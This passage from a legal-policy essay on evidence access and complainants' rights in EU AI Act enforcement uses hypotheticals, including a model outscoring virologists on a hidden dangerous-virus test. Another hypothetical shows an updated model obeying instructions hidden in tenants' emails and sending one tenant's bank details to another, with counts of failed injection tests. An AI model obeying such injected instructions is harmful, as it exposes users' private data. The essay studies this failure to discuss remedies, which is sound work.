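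A federal appeal court ruled that the government had violated due process by taking Ralls's property without first telling the company what it intended to do, showing it the unclassified evidence and letting it reply. The court did not order disclosure of the classified evidence, a summary of it or a special advocate. Judges could not review the president's security findings, so nobody outside the government tested the secret part of the case. The two sides later settled.

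Critics object that by choosing what to classify, the government also controls how much the company can answer. The government responds that it cannot explain its suspicions to a foreign-owned company without revealing what it watches. If a US agency restricted a model because of a classified test, a developer relying on *Ralls* might receive the published benchmarks and the agency's letter but not the test results behind the decision.

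US criminal law is much stricter with the government. The Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 applies when a prosecution involves classified information. The judge may let the prosecution replace a secret document with a summary or an admission of certain facts. At trial, the replacement must leave the defendant with substantially the same ability to make a defence. If no replacement meets that standard and the government refuses to disclose the document, the judge can exclude a witness's testimony, decide a point against the government or dismiss the case.

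Defence lawyers with security clearance often read secret documents that their clients may not see. But the judge may hear the prosecution alone when deciding what to remove from the documents the defence receives, and then has to guess how the defence would have used the removed material. The defence must also announce in advance which secrets it expects to reveal, which shows the prosecution some of its strategy early. The Act does not cover civil enforcement, but any authority could adopt its central idea that an authority's own case should be weakened if it chooses to keep evidence secret.

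### A test on dangerous viruses

Suppose the AI Office gives a model 200 hidden questions about laboratory work with dangerous viruses, and the model answers 65 percent correctly. A group of virologists averaged 45 percent on the same test. The developer's risk report had rated the model far less capable than a trained virologist. The Office accuses the developer of misjudging the risk, and also cites a one-page warning from a national security service that somebody had tried to use the model to grow a virus.

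The Office first has to write a summary that the developer can answer. The allegation that "the model gives dangerous help with biology" would be as vague as the one about Kadi's Albanian firms. An adequate summary would give the model version, the date, the tools and number of attempts allowed, the types of question, the score for each type and the virologists' scores, none of which would help anyone grow a virus.

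The developer's outside advisers, including a virologist, could then read all the questions and answers at the Commission's premises. The developer's own scientists would see a sample of 40 questions with the official answers. The sample must be drawn at random, because the Office could otherwise pick its best questions. If 13 of the 200 questions were faulty, a random sample of 40 would have only about a 5 percent chance of including none of them. If the scientists find no faults, there are probably no more than 12 in the whole set. Even if the model got all 12 right, removing them would leave it with 118 correct answers out of 188, or 63 percent.

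A biosecurity expert should check the sample before it leaves the building. If the expert strikes out a question as too dangerous, the Office should say so, because the remaining sample no longer represents the whole set.

The Office could also retire the test and release all the harmless questions. Replacing 200 questions might take 100 working days at two a day, which is feasible in a case that can run for years. The release has to come early enough for the developer to use the questions in its reply. Retiring a test doesn't help with dangerous questions, because a question that would help an attacker this year will probably still be useful to attackers in ten years. Bucknall and colleagues suggest keeping tests private when they depend on security information and being more open about the rest. The Office could apply that principle to each question.

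Next, the developer's expert proposes changes to the test, and a neutral expert runs them. Only the number of correct answers comes back.

| Set-up | Correct answers out of 200 |
|---|---|
| The Office's original test, with web search and the best of five attempts | 130 |
| Without web search | 112 |
| With web search but only one attempt | 92 |
| The original test with the filters that customers meet | 14 |

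The virologists had only one attempt at each question. On the same terms the model does about as well as they did, so the Office would have to withdraw its claim that the model outperforms them. That score would still hurt the developer, because it contradicts a risk report that placed the model far below the virologists. The result with filters would help the developer only if the accusation concerned the product as customers use it.

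A neutral expert has an advantage over a special advocate, because the developer can respond to one result by asking for another test. The two sides would have to agree on the expert, the number of runs and who pays, and the expert should not work for the Office on the case. Tests in secure enclaves that let neither side see the other's secrets could do part of the expert's work, as long as somebody still checks the test questions.

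The Office should drop the security service's warning from its case. If the service will not say who used the model, when, and what the model answered, the Office cannot defend the claim once the developer denies it. The Office could still use the warning internally as a reason to look for evidence it can disclose, such as the developer's own logs.

The Office may not need the secret test to prove a breach. Suppose the developer's files show that it consulted no virologist before release and copied its conclusion from the report on an older model. Those files would support an accusation that it never properly assessed the risk, and the developer already has them. The secret test would then matter mainly in deciding how serious the failure was, and a court that gave it little weight could still uphold the finding of a breach.

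## What complainants can see and contest

Complainants under the AI Act cannot see the file or answer the preliminary findings. EU law grants these rights mainly to those who risk punishment, and complainants face no fine. The Court of Justice held in 1987 that complainants have narrower procedural rights than the companies under investigation, in a case brought by two cigarette makers whose complaints about a rival's shareholding had been rejected.

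Yet complainants often know the harm best. Infederation, for example, complained to the Commission in 2009 about its fall in Google's search results, years before the Commission fined Google. A complainant may also be the only one who can spot a mistake in the accused company's reply. If a developer blames a customer's settings for a fault, the customer knows whether it changed them, but it can contest the claim only if it is told about it.

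### Who may complain under the AI Act

Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to think someone has broken the Act may complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products on sale. The authority must take the complaint into account, but Article 85 does not entitle the complainant to a decision, reasons or documents.

The Act leaves supervision of general-purpose models to the Commission rather than national authorities. An author who suspects that a developer trained on her books could write to the AI Office, which would not have to reply, or try to persuade a national authority to ask the Commission to act. Complaints about products a company builds on its own model should now go directly to the Commission, and Rijo reports that the Commission's exclusive power extends to firms in the same group that use them.

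Downstream providers, which build products on a general-purpose model, have a stronger right to complain under Article 89(2). Their complaint must give the model provider's point of contact, describe the facts, name the provisions at issue and explain why they believe the model provider infringed them. They may add information they have gathered themselves.

If the European Commission opened proceedings after such a complaint and wants to close them without a fine, Article 6(1) of its procedural regulation requires it to let the complainant express its views first. This should also apply when the Commission closes a case because the developer has offered commitments, and the complainant could then say whether the promised repair works.

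The right has large gaps. It begins only when the Commission formally opens proceedings, so the Commission could question a developer for a year, find nothing wrong and never have to consult the complainant. The article also sets no minimum time for a reply. It does not require the Commission to send its reasons or any documents beforehand, so a complainant might have to comment on a decision it knows only from a one-line letter.

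The accused company's advisers may read anything the complainant volunteered. A small firm may fear that the developer, as its supplier, will retaliate by raising prices or cutting off the model. The firm can ask the Commission to keep its name from the developer, but the developer may recognise it from the facts.

Industry's argument against such rights is familiar from competition law. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), an American research centre, argues that complaints cost very little to file but are expensive for the Commission to reject in detail. A popular model may have thousands of downstream providers, and some will present a price dispute as a breach of the AI Act. A developer could add that a late hearing prolongs a case the Commission already wants to drop.

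The objection is weak against Article 6(1), though, because the Commission has to hear the complainant only in cases it chose to open. The article does not require it to answer the complainant's arguments, and reading one more letter would take little work.

### What competition law gives

In EU competition law, a complainant has a right to a decision that it can take to court. The procedure works as follows.

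1. A person or company with a legitimate interest files a complaint on the Commission's form.
2. If the Commission intends to reject it, it sends its reasons and allows at least four weeks for a reply.
3. The complainant may ask for the documents behind this provisional view, but not for anyone's business secrets.
4. The complainant replies in writing. If it does not, the complaint counts as withdrawn.
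5. If the reply does not change the Commission's mind, the Commission issues a rejection decision, which the complainant can challenge in the General Court.

If the case goes ahead instead, the complainant receives a redacted statement of objections and may comment on it.

Courts let the Commission choose its priorities, so a complainant usually has to show that it overlooked or misread something. European watch repairers did this after complaining in 2004 that Swiss watchmakers would not sell them spare parts. The Commission rejected the complaint in 2008, and the General Court annulled the rejection in 2010, partly because the Commission had called the market small without working out its size. The Commission then investigated, but rejected the complaint again in 2014, and the court upheld that decision in 2017.

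In 1986 the Court of Justice ruled that a complainant may not see business secrets in any circumstances. The case began when ECS, a small British competitor of the chemicals group AKZO, complained about AKZO's prices. The Commission gave ECS some of AKZO's documents and told AKZO afterwards. The Court ruled that the Commission should have let AKZO go to court before releasing documents whose secrecy was in dispute. In an AI case, the ban on seeing business secrets could cover the most useful evidence, because a developer will usually say that its unpublished safety tests are business secrets.

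It is unclear whether a complainant under the AI Act could challenge a decision to close its case. The best argument that it could comes from a 1983 trade case, in which the Court of Justice let a federation of oilseed processors sue over the rejection of its complaint about subsidised imports. The Court reasoned that the federation had procedural rights and must be able to defend them. Article 6(1) gives downstream providers at least one such right. The author whose books were pirated has none, so her chances would be much worse.

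### The revision of Regulation 1/2003

The rights of competition complainants may soon change. In July 2025 the European Commission called for evidence on revising its antitrust procedure (*EU antitrust procedural rules (revision)*, 2025). According to Paul, Weiss (2025), an American law firm, the Commission finds the current complaints system complex and demanding on its staff. It is considering whether to abolish complainants' right to a formal decision rejecting their complaint, and whether to give complainants and other interested third parties the same procedural rights.

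ICLE supports abolishing the rejection decision. Holmes (2025), in *EU antitrust procedural rules*, opposes abolition. Simon Holmes sits on the UK's Competition Appeal Tribunal and wrote the paper with ClientEarth, an environmental charity he advises. He would instead save the Commission's time through measures such as publishing guidance on its priorities, allowing informal talks before a complaint and requiring more information from complainants at the start. He would also send every interested third party a redacted statement of objections, which the Commission now does only at its discretion. The law firm's response on LexBlog would let complainants keep the rejection decision and their enhanced rights because they take the initiative and cooperate, but would not give other third parties equivalent rights.

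Holmes claims that complainants have rights of defence, as the companies under investigation do. The 1987 cigarette judgment makes that hard to defend. His argument about judicial review is better. Courts review decisions, so if the Commission could drop a complaint without issuing a decision, nobody could have discovered in court that it had never measured the watch repair market.

The Commission planned to publish its proposal in the third quarter of 2026 and expected member states to agree on it from 2027, according to MLex's *EU antitrust review to be published by European Commission in Q3 2026* (2025). It does not seem to have published the proposal by early December.

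### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

Someone harmed by an automated decision may learn more under data protection law than under the AI Act. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria was unfavourable. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was in fact good.

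The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. The Austrian data protection authority told Dun & Bradstreet to give CK this information, but the company answered that its method was a trade secret. A Vienna court referred the dispute to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) in February 2022, and the CJEU ruled in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025).

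According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release on its ruling, the explanation of an automated credit decision must let the person understand and challenge it. A complicated formula would not do that. The Court suggested telling the customer, CK, how different data would have changed the result. Suppose, with invented figures, that CK scored 480 points, needed 500, and would have scored 510 if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one. If the company told her this, she could check whether it had the right date for her move without learning the rest of the formula.

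Too many such answers would reveal the formula. If a score is the sum of ten weighted factors, eleven well-chosen answers are enough to calculate every weight, so a company could reasonably limit how many it gives.

Under the European Court of Justice (ECJ) ruling quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, a company that wants to protect trade secrets must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which "must balance the rights and interests at issue" and decide how much the person may see. The ECJ also rejected an Austrian provision that generally denied access to business secrets.

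So the company no longer decides alone what stays secret. But an official who reads the method without CK cannot know that she moved house earlier than the records state. Before opening the documents, the official should ask her what she thinks went wrong and what she would look for.

This right helps individuals who want to know about their own data, but a software firm cannot use it against the developer of the model it uses. Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation from companies that use certain high-risk systems to make decisions, but only for the people affected. The Commission can already see the disputed documents in a case about a general-purpose model, so the first half of the Court's solution is in place. No rule yet requires the Commission to weigh the complainant's interest in seeing them.

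### Access that requires proof

Cen and colleagues, who studied American and Canadian disputes, describe how a party that holds evidence can withhold it without lying. The party first argues that the other side has not shown a need for access, because published descriptions are enough or the system played only a small part in the decision. If that fails, it argues that the material is secret. This is the "Catch-22" of the DNA software cases, and Cen and colleagues call the result the "privatization of proof".

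In one example, two Black homeowners accuse the insurer State Farm of examining Black customers' claims more strictly. They cite a survey in which Black policyholders were 39 percent more likely to need to submit extra paperwork. State Farm admits using almost two dozen automated tools but says its employees decide each claim individually. If a court accepts that, the homeowners may have to sue separately instead of as a group, and each would have less money to investigate the tools.

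A company's written promises can give complainants a claim that doesn't depend on knowing how its program works. In *Lokken v UnitedHealth*, families are suing a health insurer over a program that estimates how much care older patients need after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth's policies promised that physicians would make the decisions, and the families argue that the company broke that promise. UnitedHealth says the program only guided its physicians, but the court has let the claim proceed.

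Legislators can also lower the threshold for obtaining evidence. The EU's new product liability directive covers products, including software, sold after 9 December 2026. It lets a court order a manufacturer to disclose evidence once an injured person has shown that their claim is plausible. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, so companies that build on a model cannot.

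### The three-part test

Cen and colleagues propose a test that a judge could apply before trial. The first step is to compare each side's access to the model, data, documentation, logs, expertise, computing power and infrastructure, such as tools for running tests. They think lawyers pay too little attention to the last three, though a claimant who receives a model gains almost nothing without machines to run it on.

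In a hypothetical complaint, a company with twelve employees sells software that uses a large developer's model to answer tenants' emails for housing associations. In May the developer replaces the model with a new version under the same name. The software then starts obeying instructions hidden in incoming emails, and sends one tenant another tenant's bank details.

Every month the company tests the model on 500 emails, each containing a hidden instruction. The model obeyed three of these instructions in April and 41 in June. The AI Act requires developers to document their models' capabilities and limitations for firms that build on them. The company suspects that the developer found the weakness in testing before release and left it out of the documentation. The developer blames the system prompt, which the company did rewrite in May. The company cannot check this explanation because it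 can no longer use the old model.

**Is there a real gap in access?** The judge stops if the company could already prove its claim, or could not prove it even with everything the developer has. The company passes because its logs show that something changed but not what caused the change or what the developer knew, and the developer's records could show both. It would have failed if it had complained only that the new model was less polite, because that would not be a breach whatever the records showed.

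**Is the request proportionate?** The judge divides the benefit of the requested access by its risk. The benefit is roughly what the company would have to spend to get the same access by other means. The risk is what the developer could lose, multiplied by the chance of losing it. The request passes if its ratio is at least as high as that of the baseline, which is the least access that would reproduce the basic facts of the claim. Here, the baseline is running the 500 emails on both versions.

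| Access | Benefit | Risk | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: 500 emails on both versions | €50,000 | €10,000 | 5 |
| The developer's own pre-release results on hidden instructions | €80,000 | €10,000 | 8 |
| The weights of both versions | €200 million | €50 million (a 1 percent chance of losing €5 billion) | 4 |

On these figures the company may see the test results but not the weights. If the chance of a leak were half a percent instead of 1 percent, however, the ratio for the weights would be 8 and they would pass too, and no judge could tell those two risks apart. Cen and colleagues expect that weights would usually fail, but their formula cannot guarantee it, because the cost of training a large model makes the benefit look enormous. The ratio is more useful for making both sides state what they would gain or lose than for deciding the case.

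**Is there a safer substitute?** The developer may offer a substitute that serves the company's purpose equally well and has no worse a ratio. The developer may even withhold the evidence and accept that the judge will assume the worst about it. If the weights had passed the earlier test, this step would probably still have kept them from being disclosed, since the company does not need them.

| What the company wants to prove | What it might ask for first | Substitute |
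|---|---|---|
| The new version caused the failures | Weights of both versions | A neutral expert runs the emails on the developer's machines |
| The developer knew before release | All internal messages about the model | The date, method and result of each relevant test |
| Other customers had the same problem | Their logs | The number of similar reports each month, without names |

The expert would run the 500 emails four times, testing each version with both the old and the new system prompt. The number of hidden instructions the model obeyed might be as follows.

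| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 3 | 6 |
| New version | 39 | 41 |

The new prompt accounts for two or three extra failures and the new version for about 35. The developer's explanation is wrong, and the company has proved it with four numbers that contain no information about how the model works. If the old version had failed 40 times with the new prompt, the complaint would have been unfounded, and the company would have known to change its prompt back.

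This experiment proves what caused the failures but not what the developer knew, so it cannot replace the pre-release results. It also works only if the developer kept the old version. Developers propose the substitutes, so they will tend to offer whatever hurts them least. A judge needs technical help to notice that a summary stating "no significant change in our tests" cannot replace the results themselves.

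The test is meant for judges in lawsuits, and the AI regulation gives complainants no access to the evidence. But the Commission could ask the same questions when it decides what to check and what to tell a complainant. It can run the four tests itself if the developer's answers do not settle the matter. Article 6(1) does not stop it from sending the complaining company the four numbers and a summary of the developer's reply when it invites that company to comment.

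### Arguments against wider access

The most serious objection to giving complainants access is that they are often competitors. ECS competed with AKZO and was also fighting it in the British courts. Under the AI Act, a rival developer could probably qualify as a downstream provider by building a small product on the model it wanted to investigate. A complaint could then become an easy way to look for secrets. Limiting access to what the claim requires would prevent much of this, because a rival that complained about missing documentation would get only the test results on that point.

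Letting complainants' advisers join the confidentiality ring would make leaks harder to prevent, because more people would read every secret in the file and some of them would also work for other developers. Small complainants would gain little. An outside expert who spent 100 hours on the file at €300 an hour would cost €30,000, which a company with twelve employees might not be able to pay. Full access would therefore mostly help large competitors, which have the strongest motive to misuse it. A summary, a chance to propose a test and a decision with reasons would help small complainants more and put fewer secrets at risk.

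Wider rights for complainants would also take time. If 40 companies complained about the same update, the Commission could not prepare a separate set of documents for each, but it could send them all one summary with the same deadline. A four-week deadline would add little to a case that can last for years, and less than closing the case by mistake and having to start again. The Commission may reopen a case if a developer misled it, but the complainant, who is most likely to notice, may never have read the developer's explanation.
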